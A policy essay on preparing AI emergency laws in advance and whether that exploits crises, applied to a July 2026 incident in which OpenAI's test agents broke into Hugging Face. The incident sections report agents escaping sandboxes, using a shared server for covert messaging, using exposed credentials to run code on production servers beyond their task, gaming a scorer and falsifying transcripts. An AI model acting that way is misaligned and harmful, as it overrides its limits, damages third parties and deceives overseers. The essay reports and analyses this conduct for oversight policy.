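The European code is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The New York law applies only from January 2027. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and Chinese guidelines from that September sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

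Gevao writes in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in a September 2025 report that the UK government lacked "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". The think tank wanted a future AI bill to let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that without such powers officials would be "scrambling to find levers" that might not work. He presented the 34 proposals as a way to cope if governments did not regulate the models themselves and more dangerous models were in wider use than anyone would like.

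Plans also need rehearsal. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis.

### Choosing what to prepare

Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) argues that this works badly for AI because experts disagree so widely about what is coming. It gives the example of Britain, where influenza was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

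Their alternative is to collect scenarios that differ from one another as much as possible and to ask what a government would have to be able to do in each. They used 28, covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyber attacks. For each scenario, a rater judges whether a capability meets a need, how effective it would be (from 1 to 3) and how much harm its use would do to others (also from 1 to 3). A cautious government could then prefer capabilities with a high "no-regret" score:

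no-regret score = share of scenarios in which the capability meets a need, effectiveness ≥ 2 and harm to others ≤ 2

Suppose cutting off a company's cloud computing would help in ten of the 28 scenarios, but would seriously harm hospitals and banks in three of those ten. The measure's score would be 7/28, or 25 percent.

In the pilot, coordination ranked highest under most of the scoring rules they tried, so they advise governments to decide now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis. The main exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of the crisis. Under that rule, the ability to mobilise institutions was useful in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing models already in use came first at 32 percent. They also judged that governments would usually have to prepare 12 of the 13 rated capabilities in advance, and that some loss-of-control scenarios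 needed 12 at once.

These numbers are illustrative, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. They listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves. The advice to name a lead institution takes few resources to follow and is hard to object to, but it would have been sound without the pilot.

### When an incident plan needs a new law

Most of these preparations would easily pass Klein's test. If a company reports a breach within 24 hours and an agency helps isolate the servers, nobody has used the emergency to change what the public agreed to. California and New York also adopted their reporting duties through the ordinary legislative process in 2025, and companies were free to lobby against them.

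The powers that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants are harder to classify. An order restricting access to a widely used model would affect everyone who relies on it, so Parliament would have to authorise such orders. If Parliament did so when there was no crisis, it would be following Scarry's advice to deliberate beforehand in order to act fast later. But if it passed the same clauses in the months after an incident, with the incident as the reason, they would need the same tests as any other prepared measure.

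Britain moved from one position to the other in the summer of 2026. In September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. A British politician writing for PoliticsHome used the Hugging Face break-in to urge the House of Lords to take up a "kill-switch" amendment to the same bill. In the United States, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate and a government able to respond, all "in place before the next major incident". Her proposal shows how closely the two kinds of preparation can overlap, because it uses past incidents to argue for powers that would be used in the next one.

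Someone also has to decide when an emergency has begun. A law can settle this with a trigger, a condition set in advance that allows officials to use a power. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately left triggers out of their method and call the omission "a real limit". Ackerman could assume in his emergency constitution that a terrorist attack would be obvious to everyone. But even the company that built an AI system may not notice that the system has copied itself to a rented server, and officials and developers could argue for weeks about whether this counts as an emergency.

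Chatham House has gone further than most in saying how to limit such powers. Its report *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments set trigger conditions in advance and make emergency decision-making democratically accountable. In the detailed version of the proposal, the powers take effect automatically when a trigger is met. They would let officials demand data, impose temporary restrictions on operations and open international channels. Chatham House wants scrutiny, judicial limits and strict transparency so that governments do not create a "regime of exception".

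These are the right kinds of limit, but each needs more detail. Automatic activation would stop a minister from declaring an emergency for convenience only if the trigger is precise and someone other than the minister can check it. Chatham House doesn't say who would check it, how soon a court would review an order, or when the powers would lapse. Without those rules, a broadly worded power could be used much like the blank deportation warrants of the Red Scare.

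### A playbook for the first month

The texts about which measures to pass after an incident are much closer to Klein's subject, because their writers openly discuss how to use a crisis. Many of them use the term "warning shot" for an AI incident that is serious enough to show a larger danger but small enough to recover from.

gabsherm advises people worried about AI to get to know the congressional staff who draft bills, since members of Congress listen to people they trust before they listen to outside experts. Their proposals should be short enough to anchor a negotiation and good enough to survive scrutiny, and the relevant officials should have seen them before the crisis. Advocates should also circulate their definition of the problem early, so that industry does not fill the "narrative vacuum" after an incident.

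Much of this is ordinary lobbying, and gabsherm points out that industry does far more of it, with over 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists. The choice of precedents, which include the PATRIOT Act, is more troubling. The act shows that having a text ready works, but preparation worked just as well for section 213, which had little to do with the attacks. Advocates who study only how quickly the act passed will copy the part of its history that is hardest to justify.

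Other advocates, in online discussions among people who work on AI safety, have called for a written playbook covering the first 72 hours, the first week and the first month. It would settle in advance:

- who drafts the public explanation
- who briefs policymakers
- which respected outsiders are asked to vouch for it
- which policy the group asks for
- which bad proposals it rebuts before they spread
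- which people abroad it contacts

This is still an outline, and its proponents haven't divided the tasks among the three periods. They put most weight on the first 72 hours, and within that time they want someone to give the people who can act a credible explanation and a concrete request. They also think most of the explaining has to happen before any incident, because people who have never heard of the danger won't connect the incident with it.

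The list doesn't include finding out what happened. The same advocates want better detection, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, but nobody on the list has the job of waiting for the investigators' account or changing the request if the account doesn't support it. The advocates would choose policies that reduce the risk of human extinction, that policymakers will remember, and that most of the AI safety community can support. A policy could meet all three criteria even if it would have done nothing to prevent the incident.

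It is also unclear whether the community could agree on what to request. One advocate warned that a government might restrict the release of AI models while letting companies continue training them at full speed, which could do more harm than good. Another replied that restricting releases would cut the companies' income and so slow the whole field. The response was that people would then learn less about the models before much more capable ones arrived. They disagree about a central policy, and the week after a disaster would be a bad time to argue about it. Another participant doubted that the community should seek consensus at all, because a group that makes agreement its goal may settle on a position nobody outside it shares.

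### Treaties kept ready

Chatham House argues for preparation at the international level. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding rules on advanced AI are nearly impossible at present. The United States has no reason to constrain its own companies by treaty, China won't accept outside inspection of its models, and other countries fear losing access to the technology. A crisis could change this because it would "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes and elevate coordination as a solution".

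Chatham House therefore recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, and considers the Kigali Amendment an example. Governments would settle an agreement's scope, main obligations and enforcement method before a crisis. They would write it in modules, so that they could use the parts that suited the crisis and adjust them later. The agreement would rely on existing enforcement bodies wherever possible, because new ones take too long to set up. Governments could discuss a draft in quiet times without committing to sign it, which would give them room to explore compromises.

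The modules could help governments match their measures to the crisis. If the crisis were an AI-designed pathogen, they could adopt the module on biological weapons without the one on financial markets. But they might not be so selective, since the finished modules would give them many more prepared measures than Chilcot's back pocket held.

A full draft bill is also easier for outsiders to judge than a strategy. The campaign group ControlAI has written one for Britain. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence and set up powers to monitor and control work that might lead to it. Someone who thinks the ban is excessive can read the clauses and say so now. But presenting a bill aimed at superintelligence as the answer to an accident with a less capable system would require a careful argument.

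### What would support Klein's charge

Wilkinson and colleagues write that a damaging, highly visible event may create a situation in which resistance to change "collapses". Klein says much the same about shock, but as an accusation, so she could quote this passage against them. A defender can fairly answer that the resistance here comes mostly from powerful governments and companies rather than from hurricane victims in a shelter, and Coffee would recognise the point. But a government's veto over a treaty can also protect citizens who don't want the treaty, and we can't tell from the word "veto" whose objections are being overcome.

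The advocates' interest in moving first is also open to the charge. They believe that the first plausible explanation of an incident tends to stick, which gives an advantage to the group that offers it. Their reason is partly defensive. A company whose system has caused harm will probably describe the incident as a fault in one product, and it will have most of the evidence. Officials might also conclude that their country must develop such a powerful technology faster. If advocates stay silent for a month, the public will hear only from others. Still, advocates who prepare an explanation before an incident can't base it on the facts of that incident. At most they can describe what kinds of failure to expect, and when they use the explanation they should say what they don't yet know.

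Presenting one incident as a sign of a general danger carries a similar risk. Several advocates explicitly recommend doing this, and Chatham House says that incidents "must be framed as collective international threats". Sometimes that description will be accurate. The elixir deaths of 1937 did reveal a general danger, and Congress could see that from how they had happened. But an AI accident caused by one badly configured test in one country may not be an international threat, and nobody can know beforehand whether an accident will be of that kind. Chatham House also recommends joint investigations, independently verified evidence and an audit of what failed. Those recommendations would be more reassuring if advocates had to wait for the findings before deciding how to frame the incident.

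Some of the advice is about how alarming to make the same facts look. In experiments on climate change led by Grace Liu and Rachit Dubey, people who saw a record of whether a town's lake froze each winter perceived a bigger change than people who saw a curve of the town's temperatures. Advocates have taken this as a lesson for AI, where progress is gradual and people get used to it. Showing people whether a line has been crossed can be honest, and safety engineers do it routinely. It becomes exaggeration when someone looks at the data first and then chooses the line that causes the most alarm.

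The advocates who want to prepare for warning shots also say that nobody should induce one, that such events are often tragedies, and that a good strategy should work even if none ever comes. They call heavy reliance on warning shots a common mistake, and they worry that a group that sounds the alarm after every small incident will lose credibility. Wilkinson and colleagues say that crises are not desirable and have not reliably produced good governance.

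These statements are a good answer to any suggestion that the writers want to cause a disaster. They are less reassuring about exaggeration, since someone can sincerely hope that nothing bad happens and still overstate an incident when one occurs. Some advocates have said publicly that they hope for a warning shot. Hoping for one is not the same as causing one, but it makes a promise to report the next incident soberly harder to believe.

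### Whether the first explanation wins

The argument for moving within 72 hours depends on some advocates' claim that communications research puts the decisive period at 48 to 72 hours. They cite the political scientists Shanto Iyengar and Robert Entman. In his best-known work, Iyengar showed people different television reports and found that stories about a single poor person led viewers to blame the poor, while stories about poverty as a trend led them to blame society. This is good evidence that it matters whether a story presents one case or a general pattern, but Iyengar was not measuring how soon after an event an interpretation becomes fixed, and Entman's best-known work is not about that either.

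Entman's research gives the claim more support. He compared American coverage of two airliners shot down by mistake, a Korean one by the Soviet Union in 1983 and an Iranian one by the US Navy in 1988. Journalists mostly treated the Soviet attack as an outrage and the American one as a technical failure, in line with what officials in Washington told them. So an early explanation can last. But these explanations came from the White House and the Pentagon, whose statements journalists have to report, whereas they can ignore a small non-profit's press release.

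In *Crisis Exploitation* (2009), the political scientists Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell used 15 cases to study what they called framing contests, in which officials and their critics argue about how serious an event was, who caused it and what should change. One side may call the event an unfortunate accident that requires no change in policy, while another calls it a threat to the existing order or an opportunity to replace it. All sides try to exploit the crisis, including those who want nothing to change.

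This supports the advocates' belief that framing matters and that their opponents will also frame the incident, but it doesn't support the 72-hour rule. According to Boin and his colleagues, the outcome also depends on whether the cause seems to lie outside the government's control, how close the event is to an election, how the media cover it and what kind of official inquiry follows. An inquiry may take a year, and its report can reopen an argument that one side thought it had won. Boin and his colleagues also presented their work as the foundation for a theory, and their 15 cases can't be used to calculate how often the first explanation wins.

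The Madrid train bombings are a counterexample, from a book of case studies that the three had edited a year earlier. On 11 March 2004, almost exactly 72 hours before a general election, bombs on commuter trains killed more than 190 people. The Spanish government quickly blamed ETA, the Basque separatist group, and kept doing so as evidence pointed to Islamist militants. Although the government had the authority of office and had given the first explanation, voters removed the governing party on 14 March, and many accused it of having misled them. For an AI safety group, a wrong explanation in the first three days could be worse than none, because opponents would quote it in later debates.

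### When a warning shot has led to an international agreement

Even a correct and timely explanation may achieve little abroad. Advocates who have compared past disasters find that five conditions tended to be present when a disaster led to an international agreement: an institution already existed that could bring governments together and draft a text, the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, the main governments had political reasons to cooperate, and a workable solution was available.

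| Event | What helped or was missing | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Clear cause, but no harm across borders | No treaty; voluntary safety reviews from 1982 |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | All five conditions | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | All five conditions | Two conventions within five months |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Global harm, but a disputed origin and rival governments | Pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States |

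The ozone case shows how much regulation can depend on industry's interests. Chemists warned in 1974 that industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and manufacturers resisted regulation for a decade. By the time governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the UN's environment programme had prepared the negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont saw a profitable market in substitutes.

These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the advocates picked well-known cases, the conditions overlap, and it's easier to recognise "political reasons to cooperate" after governments have cooperated. But if the list is even roughly right, it should lower expectations for AI. No international body combines technical knowledge of AI with the standing to convene rival governments. Investigators may struggle to tell whether a failure came from the model, the way a company deployed it or someone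 who misused it. Draft treaties meet one of the five conditions, and the playbooks mostly address that one and the politics.

This is why some of the same advocates recommend using small incidents to pursue modest goals. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. No treaty followed, but operators worldwide copied the model after Chernobyl.

Chernobyl is the best precedent for having a text ready before an accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published non-binding guidelines in 1984 and 1985 on warning neighbouring countries about a radioactive release and on helping one another after an accident. The Soviet Union said nothing about the explosion until Swedish workers detected the fallout two days later. In September 1986 governments turned the guidelines into two binding conventions, one of which required the warning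 that Moscow had not given. Neither dealt with the larger danger of badly designed and badly run reactors, and governments did not adopt a convention on that until 1994.

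## The 2026 Hugging Face incident put to the tests

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the measures already drafted for such an event were mostly American bills and company proposals rather than treaties. Judging whether these measures suited the incident requires a fairly detailed account of what happened. OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, each published one on 26 August.

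### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well the agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of characters as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

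The agents could all reach one shared internal server, which supplied software packages. In May, agents in earlier training runs had discovered that they could use it to leave notes for one another and to get onto the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. OpenAI's technical report says that staff traced the alert to agents using the server as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server. OpenAI took it offline, closed some of the holes and resumed testing on 7 July.

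Within about a day the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used them along with previously unknown flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion the next day and announced the connection on 21 July. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking, with some help from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

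METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. Within hours they worked out how to produce the required strings without solving anything, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

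METR's independence had limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. The earlier incidents in training were out of scope. The evidence on the warning signs of May and June, which matter most for judging the measures, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. It is at least unflattering to the company, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed it up as a failure to notice several warning signs and act on them.

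### Whether the agents went rogue

Many news reports said that the models had "gone rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the term. She thought it kept people from distinguishing autonomy from a badly designed reward on a task the system "was directed and given access to do", Common Dreams reported. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who worked on the company's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

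They are right about the motive, since both investigations trace the attack to the agents' efforts to pass a test. But saying that the agents were only completing an assignment leaves out that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and that some of them recognised it was outside their task. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but might still reach the goal. Others declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

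The choice of word matters because it affects which remedies seem justified. A badly designed test in an insecure sandbox would be a reason for Congress to look at engineering standards, while a developer losing control of its systems would also give supporters of much stricter limits a case to cite. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called the incident "a quintessential warning shot" in July, a month before the investigators reported, and OpenAI later adopted the term. The evidence supports the term in a narrow sense. Capable agents got through a barrier that OpenAI had tested, did real but recoverable damage, and could do the same elsewhere. However, OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. If that is right, the incident is much better evidence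 about tests run with the safeguards off than about the products people use.

### What was ready before July

| Measure | What it does | First public version | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | Lets the state designate outside assessors of AI risk | 21 February 2025 | Signed 9 September |
| AB 1405, California | Registers AI auditors and sets standards for them | 21 February 2025 | Signed 9 September |
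| FRONTIER Act | Requires safety plans, outside review and incident reports | Draft of 4 June 2026; introduced 23 July | One author rewriting it |
| Anthropic's federal bill | Requires tests, outside review and incident reports; lets a court halt a model | Framework of June 2026; bill reported in November | Private draft |
| Secure AI Development Act | Sets up tests before release and voluntary incident reports | 21 July 2026 | Not passed |
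| AI Kill Switch Act | Requires the ability to shut systems down | 23 July 2026 | Not passed |
| Senate duty-of-care bill | Requires design against catastrophic risk; lets the government block a release | Terms reported 11 September 2026 | No agreed bill by 29 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bars release of superintelligence; pauses advanced development | September 2026 | Not passed |
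| White House accord | Companies promise internal controls and outside auditors | 29 September 2026 | Signed, voluntary |

The two California bills were about 17 months old when the agents reached Hugging Face. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) shows that the auditors' bill had a hearing in April 2025. That bill had passed the Assembly by June. LegiScan's *CA SB813*, a copy of the legislature's record, shows that the other bill passed the state Senate in January 2026 and an Assembly committee on 1 July.

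Some of the federal bills look like responses to the incident but were largely prepared before it. Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so his staff had almost certainly written most of it earlier. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that they then split it into separate bills and introduced the one on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) dates the FRONTIER Act itself to June, which is too early, but the draft containing its main ideas does predate the incident.

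On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, used the political scientists' term in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405. He said that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills before and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. The legislature had already passed all four, so the endorsement came too late to change their text or win them votes. The governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day.

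In the post, Lehane argues from the abilities of OpenAI's next model, Astra, and from early signs that AI is speeding up AI research. He doesn't name Hugging Face, but one of his requests closely describes the incident. He asks that companies be required to notify any organisation whose security their models get past during development or testing.

That same month, it became public that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over the duty of care, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both houses. On 29 September, according to the Associated Press, President Trump and six technology companies signed a non-binding accord under which the companies would police themselves. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reported that Anthropic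 had given members of Congress a draft law based on its June framework.

### Fit

The measures that fit the incident best would make companies monitor their internal tests and stop them when something goes wrong, while controls on model releases fit it worst. Several failures had to happen in sequence before the agents reached Hugging Face, so each measure can be compared with the failure it would have corrected.

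Containment failed because the shared server had flaws OpenAI did not know about. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". AI Central, a newsletter that quotes him, complains that the proposed remedies ignore this failure. A duty of care, an audit or an evaluator inside the company does not specify how to build a sandbox, manage flaws in internal systems or run a dangerous test.

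This is a good criticism, and it applies to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A technical standard for such tests would have addressed both cases. The closest proposal in Congress is Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Crowell & Moring, it would direct the federal standards institute, NIST, to write standards for the secure use of AI agents, with several layers of protection. Although the bill uses the disputed word in its title, it is closer to what the critics want than most rival bills are.

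OpenAI's monitoring failed as well as its sandbox. The company already had tools that read its agents' written reasoning and flag misbehaviour, but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current tools would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A legal duty to monitor internal testing would directly address this failure. An outside auditor could also have found the gap by asking which tests the monitors covered, so the critics are wrong to dismiss audits altogether.

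OpenAI's estimate is probably optimistic, since the company was assessing its own product and already knew what to look for. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, so the record a monitor checks isn't always reliable. Monitoring also fails if nobody acts on an alert. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had an alert and a correct explanation of it, but they let the run continue. The company has since told responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A law that required monitoring without such a rule would not have prevented the June mistake.

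Incident reporting fits this case poorly. A deadline of 24 or 72 hours from discovery would have changed little, because OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July, a day after its own systems flagged the activity. A duty to report near misses might have done more. If OpenAI had been obliged to tell an agency in June that test agents were reaching the internet without permission, somebody outside the company might have asked why the tests were continuing. But Lehane's proposed duty begins only when models have got into another organisation's systems. In May, agents in a separate training run had used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the site. A warning about that could have put Hugging Face on its guard, but reporting depends on monitoring, and OpenAI could have given a warning only if it had noticed the activity.

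The measures aimed at release, including the Senate negotiators' power to block one and the pre-release tests in Warner's bill, would not have covered the model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute said in July that the government could not rely only on tests made just before a commercial launch. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the summary of its June framework, also concentrates on blocking dangerous deployments. However, it calls for developers to secure their whole development environment against internal and external threats, which is more relevant to this incident. The later draft bill covers a model's use as well as its release, but only above a level of harm far higher than that of the July break-in.

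A shutdown requirement would also have added little. OpenAI could have stopped the run in June and chose not to. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but an official can't respond to an attack that nobody has reported, and OpenAI did not discover this one until it was over.

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would have prevented the break-in if it had been in force. But a pause on advanced development would prevent almost any accident developers could have, so one accident doesn't show that a pause is necessary. The sponsors also need to show that worse accidents are likely and that lesser measures won't stop them. They could point out that their definition of superintelligence includes the capacity to enter secured systems without authorisation, which the July agents plainly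 had. They could also argue that competing companies will keep neglecting precautions. But OpenAI had a specific precaution available and did not use it, which is a reason to require that precaution before banning the work.

The California laws do badly as responses to the July incident. Under SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, no developer has to hire an assessor or undergo an audit, and the state agency has until January 2028 to write the rules for choosing assessors. AB 1405 regulates auditors, not the companies they audit. Together the laws may create a profession that a later federal law could use, but neither would have interrupted anything in July. Their supporters still invoked the alarm. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, Sen. Jerry McNerney says that "just this week" people had learned of real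 threats to humanity from powerful AI systems and agents. Supporters had defended his bill for 18 months without that claim and could have continued to do so.

One proposal that fits well came from the investigators. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to look for the root causes of incidents like this one, including whether training reinforced the behaviour, and to assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. OpenAI says a training run behind its model rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have contributed to the attack. METR could not check this because the training incidents were outside the scope of its investigation.

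### Prior publicity

Klein's claim that the agenda was ready beforehand is true of most of these measures. This counts in favour of the California bills and the FRONTIER Act, because opponents could criticise their texts before anyone had heard of the break-in.

The critics used the opportunity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a very different bill from the one that passed. It would have protected developers from lawsuits over injuries and property damage if a private body had certified their system. The Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer lawyers both opposed it, and the committee warned that immunity gives people less reason to take care. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version that would have created a state commission on AI safety. The law the governor signed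 contains neither the immunity nor the commission. The critics got most of what they wanted on immunity, though the record doesn't prove that they caused these changes.

The final text was also less familiar than the bill's long history suggests. Legislators amended SB 813 eight times, including three times in August 2026, so anyone who had studied the bill in the spring would have had to read it again. A week after it became law, GovBuddy's summary still described the commission, which the legal text directly below it doesn't mention.

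The FRONTIER Act was open to public scrutiny for a shorter but useful period. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labour groups criticised the June draft because it would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. By November, Trahan was preparing a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, a change that a sponsor can cite as evidence that critics were heard.

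Anthropic's proposal does less well. Anyone could read the framework from June, but the company gave its draft bill to members of Congress privately. The general idea of blocking a dangerous model is much easier to accept than a clause that settles who may block it, what evidence they need and which state laws will lapse. The bill is an early draft, and it will become public if a member introduces it. Until then, Anthropic can claim prior publicity only for the principles.

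The Senate negotiators' bill fails the test. What people knew about it in September came from a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed the terms and noted that no text was public. So at least one lobbyist took part in talks on a bill that other companies and the public couldn't read. The Sanders and Casar bill was also new in September, but its sponsors introduced it openly, and legislators and critics can examine it while it remains stalled.

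### Scrutiny

SB 813 received more scrutiny than most crisis laws. Committees in both houses examined it over 18 months, and one held it back for the rest of 2025. The votes also give some idea of whether the incident silenced its opponents.

| Date | Vote on SB 813 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2026 | Full state Senate | 31 | 7 |
| 1 July 2026 | Assembly committee | 11 | 2 |
| 13 August 2026 | Another Assembly committee | 11 | 3 |
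| 30 August 2026 | Full Assembly | 67 | 6 |

After the Assembly vote, the Senate accepted the amended bill with nobody voting against it, so the seven senators who had opposed it in January had either changed their minds or not voted. The incident may have persuaded them, but the bill had also become weaker since January, and we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right. In the Assembly, opposition in committee was no smaller in August than before the break-in. Nothing here suggests that legislators were too shocked to object.

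The Assembly hurried the end of the process, suspending several of its rules in August and making the last amendments on the 26th, four days before the final votes. OpenAI and METR published their reports that same day, so legislators had little chance to use the findings. The haste matters less because the law imposes no duty on developers. Each house had also held a hearing on AB 1405 by July 2025, more than a year before the governor signed it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records the second hearing.

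There was little to scrutinise in Congress. By mid-September the FRONTIER Act had not had a hearing, though Obernolte hoped for one in November. Cruz had cancelled a committee session before the August recess, and the Senate talks remained private. Lehane urged Congress to act before it adjourned and called for a "bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". He argued that capabilities would soon outpace the institutions that govern them, but didn't say what harm a few more weeks of debate would do. He could have given a specific answer for a duty to monitor dangerous tests, since the tests were likely to continue, but the July incident gave no reason to hurry the children's chatbot bill that he endorsed in the same post.

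The White House accord avoided legislative scrutiny because it makes no law that Congress would have had to debate. The administration had been discussing voluntary standards with the leading companies since before the incident. In July it showed the companies a draft framework that was not available to the public, as Lau and colleagues reported at the time. That is a poor way to set standards on which other people's safety depends, even if they are not legally binding.

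### Reversibility

Neither the text of SB 813 nor its author's account of it includes an expiry date. The agency must review its criteria regularly and write procedures for suspending or removing assessors, and approved assessors must report to the legislature each year. Under the first version of the bill, an assessor's approval would have lapsed after three years. The lack of an expiry date is a minor fault, because the scheme is voluntary and so the legislature could end it without undoing much.

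The June draft of the federal package would have ended its override of state laws on model development after three years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date is sensible here, since the override would remove protections that state voters already had. Coffee's objection to sunset clauses applies less to this provision, because states would regain their powers when it lapsed. But a state couldn't easily make up for three years of lost enforcement, and companies would have good reason to press for renewal.

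Under the Senate proposal, a company could go to federal court to challenge an order blocking its model. Anthropic's draft is more protective because officials would have to persuade a judge before halting a model. Both provide a way to reverse a mistaken decision, but Reuters reported no plan in the Senate bill for revisiting the law itself.

The Sanders and Casar pause would be the hardest measure to reverse. It would last until the government had set up an agency to protect the public from AI risks. That condition may not make the pause temporary, because Congress would presumably have to create and fund the agency, and in 2026 it could not even agree on a reporting requirement. Anyone who wanted the pause to continue could also obstruct the agency. The pause would be easier to defend as an emergency measure if it set a date for Congress to vote on extending it.

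The accord has the opposite defect. Because it is voluntary, any company that signed it can go back on its promise whenever the promise becomes inconvenient, and nobody else has a say.

### Four months without a federal law

By the beginning of December, more than four months after the break-in, Congress had passed none of the federal bills in the table. At the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar expected no committee action before the election. Cruz said they had no bipartisan agreement on the text. Legislators still kept writing bills. Warner introduced another with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

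This is hard to reconcile with a successful use of shock. Opponents of the bills could negotiate, object and wait, and nobody rushed a federal statute past them. Some participants may still have tried to exploit the crisis and failed. The delay also isn't evidence that the drafts were good, and it doesn't make the Senate bill any less secret.

The delay is also a problem for those who favor preparing measures in advance. The problem was front-page news and several texts were ready, but there was no agreement on who should test the models or how much power the government should have. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream had not joined the problem and policy streams. A finished draft could not create that agreement, as the Kigali negotiations had already shown. It is also too early to call the window wasted, because Congress took longer to pass both the 1938 drug law and the cyber reporting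 law.

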